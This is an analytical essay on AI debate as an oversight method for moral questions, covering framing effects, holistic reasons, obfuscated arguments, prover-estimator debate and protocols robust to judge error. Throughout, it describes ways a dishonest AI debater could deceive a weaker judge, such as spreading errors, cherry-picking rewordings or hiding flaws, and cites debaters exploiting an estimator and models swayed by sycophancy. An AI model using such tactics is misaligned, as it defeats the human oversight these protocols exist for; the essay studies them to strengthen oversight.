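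Moral intuitions also depend on wording. People are more willing to divert the trolley when asked about saving five people than when asked about killing one. McDonald (2021) calls this a valence framing effect, in which a judgement depends on whether the description stresses good or bad outcomes.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from such results that moral intuitions are generally unreliable. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that he never shows how likely a frame is to change someone's answer. She calculates this from an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a defect. Participants judged versions in which Kathy is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% thought the lie was worse if Kathy was a friend, compared with 66% when the friend version came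 first. The 22-point difference means that a participant picked at random had about a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order.

Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a 45% chance of error would be too high for a belief to be justified, and 22% is well below that. And a person whose answer depends on the order is wrong in only one of the two orders, so if both are equally common, the order effect guarantees errors in only about 11% of answers. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the framing studies support a general distrust of moral intuitions.

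The 22% is an average over people who may differ in ways that could matter a great deal in a debate. If the order only ever moves people in one direction, then out of 100 people, 66 would always say that lying to the friend is worse, 12 would never say so, and 22 would change their answer depending on the order.

| Version heard first | Answer | People out of 100 | Chance that the other order would change it |
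|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Worse to a friend | 88 | 22/88 = 25% |
| Stranger | Not worse | 12 | 0% |
| Friend | Worse to a friend | 66 | 0% |
| Friend | Not worse | 34 | 22/34 = 65% |

Suppose the judge heard about the friend first and concluded that the lies were equally bad. Bob can say that this conclusion probably depended on the order. If the judge had instead said that lying to the friend was worse, Alice couldn't make the same objection. So an order effect can give the judge a reason to doubt one answer but not the other. It still doesn't show that the other answer is true, because the experiment doesn't show in which order the 22 people were right.

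These calculations compare different people for each order, so they may hide some of the instability. If 30 people in 100 changed their answers one way and 8 the other, the difference would be only 22 points, even though 38 people changed. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing different people can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and they tested four types of effect by giving the same people both versions.

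*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) raises the different worry that framing may change how strong an intuition is without changing the verdict. In a standoff, such a change could decide the debate without reversing either side's intuition.

### The same effects in language models

When the judge is a language model, Alice can give a fresh copy of it the same cases in the other order and see whether its verdict on this question changes. She then doesn't need to argue from averages. She couldn't run this test on a human judge, who can't forget having already heard the cases.

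*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) ran a test like this before and after training a model on moral argument, with the model scoring its own answers. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the rate at which the model accepted a user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. In a test that told conflicts from each party's side, the model tended to agree with whoever was telling the story, and its rate of moral sycophancy barely fell, from 45.3% to 44.0%. A debater who checked only for order effects would have thought the judge much improved and missed that a one-sided account could still easily sway it.

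Emotion also influences models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that inducing positive emotions led them to judge actions more acceptable, while negative emotions did the opposite. The induced emotions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. More capable models were less susceptible, which is a problem for debate because the judge is meant to be weaker than the debaters and so may be more easily swayed.

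The form of the question can also affect a model's moral judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same but varied how the story was told and how the model had to answer. The answer format affected the verdict, including, in many cases, whether the model blamed the narrator. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that wording that highlights particular moral values shifts models' judgements differently in different languages, so a judge that passes a test in English might fail it in Russian.

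Whether models are worse than people in this respect is unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). That study presented each pair of wrongs to models in both orders, a standard precaution that debate designers could copy. This would help with order effects, but there are too many possible wordings to try them all.

### When both debaters debunk

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the footbridge case again. Bob says pushing the man is wrong. Alice replies that the judge thinks so only because humans evolved to recoil from using muscular force on each other, and she cites the pole and trapdoor cases. Bob asks what supports her own answer, and she says five deaths are worse than one. He replies that evolution explains this intuition too, because creatures that didn't mind dying left few descendants. Alice says evolution gave us no concern for strangers, and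 Bob answers with the case of the man counting grass.

Bob can also reply that if muscle power is irrelevant, the push and the switch may be morally alike, but Alice hasn't shown that both are right. Perhaps both are wrong, and we tolerate the switch only because our sense of alarm evolved before switches existed. This would fit Thomson's later view that a bystander must not divert the trolley.

Even if everything Alice and Bob have said about the causes of their intuitions is true, the judge still doesn't know whether to push. Suppose Bob's intuition starts at strength 1 and Alice's at 0.8, and a successful debunking halves an intuition's strength. If both debunkings succeed, Bob still wins, by 0.5 to 0.4. If only Alice debunks Bob's intuition, she wins by 0.8 to 0.5. The result depends on which origin stories the judge believes, and a skilled debater may be able to tell a convincing one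 about either intuition.

Debunkers who appeal to history face the same difficulty. Singer suggests that people may oppose euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for nearly two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have traced Singer's own utilitarianism to Christian morality.

Undercutting therefore doesn't automatically favour the true side, but it can favour one side if experiments find an effect on one intuition and not on its rival. Suppose 100 rewordings change the judge's verdict on the push 40 times, but change its view that five deaths are worse than one only twice. Alice then has an objection that Bob can't simply turn against her. Her intuition is more stable than his, but a stable intuition may still be false, since a slaveholding judge might approve of slavery in all 100 wordings of a question about it.

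A debater can also gain an advantage by finding a cause of an intuition that both sides already consider irrelevant. Most of the students Uhlmann and colleagues surveyed said that a victim's race should not matter. If changing the victim's name changes the judge's verdict, neither debater can easily argue that the name was a good reason for it. The slaveholder is vulnerable too if he agrees that people shouldn't judge cases in which they have money at stake. He could reply that his opponent's upbringing may have shaped her view, but that is a weaker objection because his upbringing may have shaped his view too.

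Agreement about which features are morally relevant may be more stable than agreement about particular cases. *Intuitions about moral relevance*, by Dabbagh, discusses a study in which framing didn't affect people's intuitions about which features of a scenario were morally relevant, although he doesn't think the findings entirely support those who trust intuitions. If the result holds up, a judge could use these more stable intuitions to assess the less stable ones. Pointing to an intuition's evolutionary origin would be less useful, because even if the debaters agree that evolution is irrelevant to moral truth, they will find that it influenced both their intuitions.

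Debaters could still abuse the tests. A debater that can try thousands of rewordings will probably find a few that change almost any verdict, and it will show the judge only those. For a fair comparison, both intuitions should be tested with the same rewordings, and someone other than the debaters should choose them before seeing any results.

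## Can a flaw be isolated when a verdict rests on weighing many considerations?

Even if Bob discredits one of the judge's intuitions, Alice's verdict may still hold because it rests on several others. In the prime debate, by contrast, one wrong number was enough to refute her. A moral verdict often comes from weighing harms, promises, benefits and rights together, and a mistake about one of them matters only if it is large enough to change the verdict.

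A short debate follows only one line of argument, so the judge must be able to assess the disputed part by itself and know what follows if it is wrong. For conclusions that rest on many lines of evidence, Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any aspect of the summary, until the debate narrows to a single consideration. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by "a simple operation like addition", but they are not sure that it gives the right outcome otherwise.

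### Finding a misstated weight

Suppose a doctor learns that a patient has an inherited disease, and the patient forbids her to tell his brother. Alice says the doctor should tell the brother anyway. Alice gives each consideration a weight, positive if it favours telling him. The last column shows the weights the judge would give after careful thought.

| Consideration | Alice's weight | Judge's considered weight |
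|---|---|---|
| The brother could get early treatment | +6 | +6 |
| The brother has asked to know about family illnesses | +2 | +2 |
| The doctor would break a confidence | −4 | −4 |
| Other patients might stop confiding in doctors | −1 | −5 |
| Total | +3 | −1 |

Bob asks for subtotals. Alice gives +8 for the first two considerations and −5 for the last two, for a total of +3. Bob disputes the −5, so she divides it into −4 and −1, and he disputes the −1. The judge now only has to decide how much it matters if other patients stop confiding in doctors. If the judge scores that at −5, the total becomes −1 and Alice loses. As in the prime debate, each round halves the list.

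Alice could make the lie harder to expose by spreading it across all four weights. If she gives them as +7, +3, −3 and −4, each is wrong by only 1 and the total is still +3. A judge who can tell that 57 is not prime may be unable to tell whether a weight should be −4 or −5. Even if Bob proves that one weight is wrong, correcting it leaves the total at +2, so no single flaw decides the debate.

Honest arguments have weak points too, and a rule that one flaw loses the debate would punish Alice for mentioning them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. If Alice says there is a 30% chance that other patients would stop confiding, Bob has to show that 30% is the wrong figure, because she has already granted that the outcome is uncertain. Irving and colleagues want experiments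 before anyone relies on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The scoring rule can also reward exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

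This works for the claim that patients would confide less, because a survey could eventually test it. But a moral weight, such as −4 for breaking a confidence, can only be scored against somebody's judgement, so a debater trained this way would learn to predict that person's judgement.

### Reasons that may not add

The doctor's case assumed that moral considerations have weights that add up. Many philosophers doubt this. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing past wrongs, showing gratitude and not harming others. He thought that each always counts for something, but that no fixed ranking determines which takes priority when they conflict. He thought we have to judge the particular case and can never be certain of the answer. If Ross is right, a debater can't settle such conflicts by asking the judge to rank values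 in advance, as in Bench-Capon's framework.

Ross's view still allows a judge to weigh each duty in the case at hand and add up the results. G. E. Moore had already warned against assuming that we can add values. *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates his point with a team of mediocre footballers who play well together and so beat a team of brilliant individualists. A judge who scored the players one by one would pick the wrong team without making a mistake about any player.

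A common way of arguing about ethics also relies on the unstated assumption that moral factors add. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance with another who plans to do the same, but sees the boy slip and lets him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such a pair of cases shows what a factor contributes elsewhere only if it contributes the same amount everywhere, as it would if factors added.

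Suppose instead that the considerations multiply. A death counts as −5, we double this if the agent killed the victim, and we then multiply by the strength of the victim's claim not to be harmed. For an innocent victim, whose claim is 1, killing scores −10 and letting die scores −5. For a murderous attacker, whose claim is 0, both score 0. A debater who shows the judge only the two attacker cases can truthfully say that killing and letting die score the same. Alice and Bob have argued about trolleys almost entirely by comparing pairs of cases, so a dishonest debater could mislead the judge by choosing which pairs to compare.

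Jonathan Dancy goes further with his holism about reasons, which holds that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them. But if you discover that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you no longer have any reason to return it to the friend.

Consent seems to affect how other considerations count. Suppose researchers give someone a painful injection to learn something useful. The pain weighs −4, the knowledge weighs +3, and consent has no value when there is nothing to consent to. But if the person consents, the pain stops counting against the injection.

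| What the case contains | Sum of the separate weights | Verdict on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | −4 | −4 |
| Consent | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | +3 | +3 |
| Pain and knowledge | −1 | −1 |
| Pain, knowledge and consent | −1 | +3 |

Alice says the experiment was acceptable, with a total of +3. When Bob asks for the parts, she has no honest subtotals to give. If she gives the pain as −4, her parts add up to −1. If she gives it as 0, Bob can ask the judge how bad the pain is, and the judge, thinking about pain by itself, will say −4. Alice would then lose while telling the truth, by the same method that exposed her lie about the doctor.

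Bob may instead argue that the consent was not good enough, because the volunteer badly needed the fee. If consent cancelled only half the harm, the verdict would be +1. To decide how much harm the consent cancelled, the judge has to consider the pain, the fee, the volunteer's alternatives and the purpose of the research together, so the dispute is again about the whole case.

Roger Crisp has defended the more traditional view that ultimate reasons don't change from case to case. On his view, examples like Dancy's describe the reasons incompletely. Perhaps the real reason to return a book is that this gives it back to its rightful owner, which never applied to the thief. Similarly, we could assign the −4 to pain inflicted without consent. The volunteer's pain is then not a reason against the injection, and the remaining weights add up to +3. Bob can attack Alice's total only by disputing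 the consent.

Another defence lets the context set each weight before anyone adds them. The pain weighs 0 in this case and −4 in another, but the total is always a sum. This makes addition compatible with holism, but it does not help the judge much, because checking the 0 still means looking at everything that might have affected it.

We can always turn a verdict into a sum by giving combinations their own weights. In the experiment, "pain with consent" would get +4. But four considerations can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. If a few well-known exceptions such as consent account for nearly all the combinations that need their own weights, debaters can list those exceptions and check them one at a time. It seems plausible that much of everyday ethics is like this. But if Dancy is right that any fact might alter the force of any other, Bob can keep proposing combinations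 that Alice left out, and the judge will need a new intuition about each.

### When the judge hears only part of the case

Even debaters who state only facts can mislead a judge who hears too few of them. In Kovařík and Carey's model of feature debates, a world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the right answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters see every feature, give their answers, and then take turns revealing one feature at a time. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but can hear only *N* from each debater. A debater does better the closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate. The model leaves out lies because the judge can check any one feature and penalise a false report.

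Optimal debaters give the right answer if it depends on at most *N* features, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Some questions are unfair because one side has more to prove. Suppose an operation is permissible only if six conditions hold, for example that the patient understood the risks and that nobody pressured them. All six hold, but the judge starts by giving each an independent 50% chance, and each debater may reveal only three facts. Alice, who argues that the operation is permissible, shows that three of the conditions hold. Bob reveals three irrelevant facts. The judge now gives the operation a one-in-eight chance of being permissible, because the other three conditions each have a 50% chance of holding.

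Other debates are unstable. In the model, this happens when the answer depends on whether the number of features with a value of 1 is odd or even, so each such feature reverses it. A moral debate could behave similarly. For example, a man who hit someone seems to have done wrong, until we learn that the other person was attacking him. The verdict reverses again if the attacker was only trying to recover a child the man had kidnapped. If the judge thinks further reversals are as likely as not, they will remain undecided until they know every relevant fact. If they think reversals are rare, they will be confident after each statement and keep changing sides. This is an extreme form of holism, because what each fact contributes depends on all the others.

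The third kind lets a debater waste time. Bob points out an unusual problem that would ruin Alice's case unless an equally unusual fact fixes it. Such a fact exists, but Alice has to use a turn to point it out. If Bob has enough of these problems, the debate ends before she can present her main argument.

Debates go better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. Both debaters should reveal their strongest facts first, and the speaking order makes no difference. But a short debate can favour the wrong side. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has one fact that is four times as likely if she is right as if Bob is, and two that are twice as likely. Bob has three facts that are each three times as likely if he is right. If each debater reveals only one fact, the judge favours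 Alice by 4 to 3, although all six facts together favour Bob by 27 to 16.

| Facts heard from each side | Alice's combined evidence | Bob's combined evidence | Judge's confidence in Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| 3 | 16 | 27 | 37% |

When Alice and Bob have each presented one fact, the judge favours Alice, though all the evidence together favours Bob. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large effect of speaking order as a warning that a debate is not leading the judge to the truth, but here the judge would favour Alice whoever spoke first. In ethics, hearing only one fact from each side puts a debater with many modest considerations at a disadvantage against one with a single vivid case.

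### A flaw that neither debater can find

More time does not help if Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a mistake but cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such obfuscated arguments. To defend a false verdict, Alice picks a claim that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both the claim and "if this claim is true, my verdict is right". Since the verdict is wrong, exactly one of these two statements is false, but Bob doesn't know which. She can then defend each statement with another uncertain claim in the same way. After five rounds she has made 32 statements, only one of which is false, and Bob can only give each about a 3% chance of being the false one.

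Moral philosophy has many arguments whose flaw is hard to locate. Someone can be sure that slavery is wrong and still be unable to say which premise of a clever defence of it is false. The mistake may be in a premise about property, or in one about what people may agree to. In the doctor's case, by contrast, Alice spread her error over four weights, and Bob knew where the errors were but could not show that any one of them mattered.

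An honest debater may also rely on experience they cannot retrace in a debate, as with the rules of thumb that Barnes described. Good moral judgement may come from such experience, built up by dealing with many quarrels, confessions and broken promises. The judge would see only a confident debater who could not say exactly what was wrong with the other side's argument.

An honest debater with a long argument looks much like a dishonest one to the judge. Every step the judge checks is correct, while the opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if, were it wrong, searching it at random would probably find a flaw. The argument must be short, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

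### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob would no longer have to find the flaw. It works as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
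4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer directly.

In each round, Bob's probabilities for the parts imply a probability for the whole. Alice gains if the implied probability differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. In the last round, a person's answer replaces Bob's probabilities.

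Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice then has to say where he is wrong, and she will probably pick a true subclaim, on which his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides her error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by only about 6 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep her gains from hiding errors this way as small as he likes, on average, without needing vastly more computing power than she has.

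The bound on his computing grows about eightfold with each subclaim he must consider at once. He needs a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. So the theory assumes that each step of an argument has only a few parts. This assumption suits a proof better than a verdict in which ten considerations all affect one another.

For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, her argument must meet two further requirements. First, she must know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. If the subclaims are moral intuitions, she must be able to predict how the person judging at the end will answer. Irving adds that without this requirement, debaters could manufacture endless independent evidence by turning the problem into algebra, which produces questions nobody can answer.

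Second, her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each part has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is never more than *ρ* × *ε*, whatever pattern the errors follow. An argument with ten premises that must all be true has a *ρ* of 10, because an error in any one can change the conclusion.

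A verdict can be additive without being stable. The weights in the doctor's case add up exactly, but the correct total is −1, so a small mistake about almost any of them could reverse the verdict. If a verdict depends only on whether a volunteer consented, however, *ρ* is just 1. So a holistic verdict can be stable, provided that few separate errors could overturn it.

Suppose Alice supports a moral principle with intuitions about ten cases, and the judge accepts the principle if more than half of them favour it. The table shows how stable her argument is. The last column gives the average reward that the theorem guarantees her for honesty, out of a maximum of 1 per round. This is 1/*ρ*³ if the argument has two levels of subclaims and is equally stable at both.

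| Intuitions in favour | How many must be wrong to change the verdict | *ρ* | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7 | about 1/19 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1/216 |

Many weak intuitions can therefore make a stable argument if nearly all of them agree. If they are closely divided, an honest debater gets almost no reward even for a correct conclusion, and training would need a great many debates to detect that reward. Bob can defeat a true but unstable argument by doubting each part a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes debate less useful without making it less safe. A false argument still fails, on average, even if it is unstable. But the moral questions people choose to debate are often close, so the loss of usefulness could be large.

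The protocol has had little testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model to use it on reading questions. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator instead of reasoning truthfully, though results from such a small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Ten intuitions or one?

Suppose all ten intuitions support Alice's principle and each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more are wrong is only about 0.16%. If all ten come from a single feeling that is either right or wrong, that chance is 10%, the same as for one intuition. Stability alone guarantees only that the chance is at most 20%, which it could reach if the mistakes always came in groups of five.

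Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that debaters can make some unstable arguments stable by supporting each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish this another way. Safety as well as usefulness therefore depends on independence, because if they get this wrong, the vote may give high confidence in a false conclusion.

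This difficulty also arises outside ethics. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that research whether the next AI system is safe. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the new system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers look reassuring, but if they all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, the true risk is much higher than it appears. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated, uncertain judgements. Debate can find a mistake in one of the papers, but here each paper may be correct on its own, and the mistake is in how someone combined them.

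Alice's ten cases could mislead a judge in the same way, even if she reports each one honestly. Suppose they include the surgeon, the footbridge and eight others in which someone uses a person's body to save several lives. Each intuition is weak evidence, 1.5 times as likely if her principle is true as if it is false. A judge who starts at even odds and treats the ten as independent will multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and become 98% confident in the principle. If all ten intuitions come from a single feeling, the judge should be only 60% confident, or 69% if they come from two independent feelings.

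Bob could try to show that the intuitions have a common source by changing one feature in every case. If all ten verdicts change once nobody uses the victim's body, they probably do. Other connections would be harder to show. Checking the intuitions one at a time can't reveal them, as the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out, because each may be as reliable as Alice says. Comparing them in pairs may not be enough either, since Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Alice could avoid the problem by presenting only her three best cases, but the judge would then have to trust her choice.

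She also has a good reply to Bob's test. Ten thermometers all show higher readings on a hot day, and that doesn't make nine of them useless. If using people really is wrong, ten sound intuitions about it should change together when the cases no longer involve using anyone. The important question is whether the intuitions' errors have a common source. We can check this for thermometers by comparing them with a different kind of instrument. But the judge has no separate way to measure the wrongness of using someone, and so can't use Bob's test to distinguish ten good observations of one moral fact from one prejudice that shows up in ten cases.

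A cautious judge might give the ten cases little more weight than a single case. This would stop a dishonest debater from winning by piling up examples, but it would also deny an honest debater most of the credit for a principle that explains all ten.

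## What if the judge's own moral intuitions are wrong?

Alice can get every fact right, reason carefully and still lose if her case needs a premise that the judge rejects. If the judge rejects it because of a mistaken intuition, Bob can appeal to that intuition and win with a false answer.

Most people once believed that women should not vote. No self-governing country let them vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. Suppose the judge is an elderly English landowner in 1890 who thinks women obviously have no place in politics. Alice argues that women should have the vote, and Bob argues against it.

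Alice's most direct premise is that women have as much right as men to a say in the laws they live under. The judge rejects it, so if the debate ends there, she loses. She would do better to start from things he already believes.

If he fears that voting would ruin family life, she can point out that unmarried women who pay local taxes have voted in English town elections since 1869, with no sign of such harm. If he says women can't understand affairs of state, she can ask why he is content to have a queen. If he says voters must be able to fight for their country, she can ask whether he should lose his own vote, since he is too old to fight. And if he thinks property makes people responsible, she can point out that a widow who owns a farm can't vote for Parliament, although many of her labourers can.

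These arguments could move a judge who wants his opinions to be consistent, but they can't move one who says only that women should not vote because they are women. John Stuart Mill complained about such opponents in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He wrote that refuting an argument may shake a belief that rests on it, but when a belief rests on feeling, its holders become more convinced with each argument they lose that the feeling must have some deeper ground.

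The judge may also misjudge the arguments themselves because of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one likes its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. Suppose Bob says that anyone who can fight for the country should vote, that women can't fight, and that women therefore shouldn't vote. This is invalid, because there could be other reasons to give someone a vote, but the landowner may not notice. If Alice says that all taxpayers should vote, that some women pay taxes, and that those women should therefore vote, her argument is valid, but he will look hard for a flaw. A related problem is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues treat it as a challenge for people who supervise AI.

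A judge without belief bias could also reject Alice's conclusion. As in the reductio about the surgeon, he could agree that her argument is valid but give up the premise that all taxpayers should vote, because he is more sure of his prejudice than of that premise.

Training on this judge's verdicts makes matters worse, because each verdict for Bob rewards his answer, and the model will learn to argue against letting women vote. If it argued for women's suffrage anyway, its designers might see that as a fault. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the general point that people might accuse a model that resists a prevailing prejudice of failing to represent human values.

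### Debate as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Debate should help biased judges who are willing to adjust when they're told about their bias, because an honest debater gains by pointing it out. It should worsen the verdicts of judges who happily accept whatever reinforces their bias, because the debaters will search for the most convincing things of that kind to tell them. In their view, debate works only for judges above a certain level of ability.

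"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" says that its threshold model, in which debate works once judges are good enough, is "only intuition". The range of judge ability between failure and success could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

One of their proposed experiments suggests why it might vary in ethics. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving them names that sounded White or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell would add a few steps of debate to the decision about whom to call back. If a debater argued against a candidate because of the name, the argument might sound obviously racist and put off at least some judges.

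It would put them off because they already disapprove of racism, whatever their habits. The landowner isn't ashamed of believing that women are unfit to vote, so Alice gains nothing by exposing that belief. The same person could be above the threshold for a prejudice that conflicts with their other beliefs and below it for one that those beliefs support.

Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but for judges, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. In 1890 all three comparisons would probably have counted against a judge who sided with Alice. Irving and Askell recognise that researchers need known answers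 to test a judge, while debate is meant for questions without them.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described something similar for AI systems that help supervise their own training. A system that starts close enough to good behaviour might move closer to it, while one that starts further away might get steadily worse. He also said that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale.

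A better debate protocol might not help the landowner. Irving points out that debate is a shortcut to the verdict people would reach if they followed every branch of the argument, and that systematic bias can make that verdict bad. If the landowner spent years on every question that bears on women's suffrage, he might still oppose it, and a perfect debate would only lead him to the same conclusion sooner. Irving's own example is that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and many organisations plan to use methods like debate to oversee automated safety research.

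### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Debate might still be safe if the judge's errors were rare, even if nobody knew which judgments were wrong. Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving proposed a protocol for this case in May 2025. It treats the judge as an oracle, as the theory of doubly-efficient debate does, but allows the oracle to be consistently wrong about some questions.

1. The designers choose a distribution of questions, *μ*, and assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of them.
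2. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to defeat her argument.
3. Bob picks a set of questions on which he will reject the judge's answers. The set may cover at most a fraction *ε* of *μ*.
4. When the debate reaches a question in Bob's set, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Bob is allowed to change some of the judge's answers. If Alice's claim is false, he can correct exactly the ones the judge gets wrong. Alice then has to convince a judge who makes no mistakes, and she fails if the underlying debate works with such a judge. If her claim is true, Bob will write in wrong answers, and she needs an argument that survives them. Hilton and Irving conclude that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an *ε*-fraction of errors.

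Suppose *μ* consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten of the judge's answers. Alice claims that women should have the vote. If she rests this claim on one intuition, that it is unjust to govern people without giving them a say, Bob can overwrite the judge's answer to that question and she loses.

She could instead offer many separate arguments for the same conclusion, such as one from taxes, one from laws about children, and one from women's record in local elections. Each depends on a different question, and she wins if the judge accepts more than half of them. The table covers the case where a judge who made no mistakes would accept every argument.

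| Alice's routes | Routes she needs | Left after Bob overwrites ten | Left if the judge is also wrong about ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 13 | 15 | 5 |
| 41 | 21 | 31 | 21 |

With 25 routes, Alice wins if the judge is right about nearly all of them. With 41, she wins even if all ten of the judge's mistakes fall on her routes and Bob overwrites the answers on another ten. To be certain of winning under this rule, she needs more than four times as many routes as the number of answers Bob can overwrite.

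The protocol doesn't require the judge's mistakes to be independent. A single prejudice could cause all ten without changing the table. This makes the protocol better than multiplying the odds for each intuition, which can produce high confidence by counting one feeling ten times.

The routes must be separate, though. If the points about taxes, children and local elections all depend on the assumption that women can judge public affairs as well as men, Bob can defeat all 41 routes by overwriting the answer to that one question. A widely shared prejudice is likely to concern this kind of assumption.

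*How to Avoid Debate*, which replaces the two debaters with a single prover, relies on a similar idea. Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the human answers it uses never changes its result. They consider this a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depended on every answer would not mean much. They suggest making fragile computations robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Either method would help if the landowner had misread the question, but would help little with his view of women, since he and most of his neighbours would give the same answer however Alice phrased it.

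Li and colleagues prove that their own protocol, which also works only for sufficiently stable problems, can't be improved on without further assumptions about the structure of the human judgements it uses. So designing a protocol that works for true moral conclusions resting on only one or two intuitions would probably require knowing more about how people's moral judgements go wrong.

Bob also can't write out his set of questions as a list, because it would have to cover every question anyone might ask. Hilton and Irving suggest a solution borrowed from cross-examination. They would save a copy of Bob before the debate, called Cliff, and ask Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. They would reset the copy after every answer so that it couldn't adapt as the debate went on. To check that Bob stays within his limit, they would also test Cliff on questions drawn at random from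 *μ*. If it rejected 40 out of 1,000 when *ε* was 1%, Bob would be claiming far too many errors. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving aren't sure how to avoid this.

### Which questions count?

A reader of the proposal objected that all the relevant answers might fall within the fraction *ε*. The reader imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that can correctly report whether any computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to a given program are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them.

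The objection also applies to ethics. Suppose *μ* covers a million questions about everything people ask, and Bob can overwrite 1% of them, or 10,000. Perhaps only 500 of the million bear on women's suffrage. Bob can then overwrite all 500, and Alice can't win, however many routes she has. A debater who had to establish that women should *not* vote couldn't win either, so the protocol avoids endorsing the prejudice only by leaving the matter undecided.

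Designers could restrict *μ* to those 500 questions, which would leave Bob only five answers to overwrite. But the landowner is probably wrong about hundreds of them. The assumption behind the protocol would then be false, and a debater could win by defending the landowner's prejudice. Broadening the range of questions makes the assumption more plausible but the protocol less useful.

Hilton and Irving themselves raise another difficulty. The judge may rarely be wrong about the questions people normally meet, but trained debaters will instead ask whatever helps them win, which may include strange cases where errors are common. Suppose the judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions, but 60% of the questions in actual debates come from that 1%. Then assuming that the judge is accurate on ordinary questions does little to show that the verdicts are safe.

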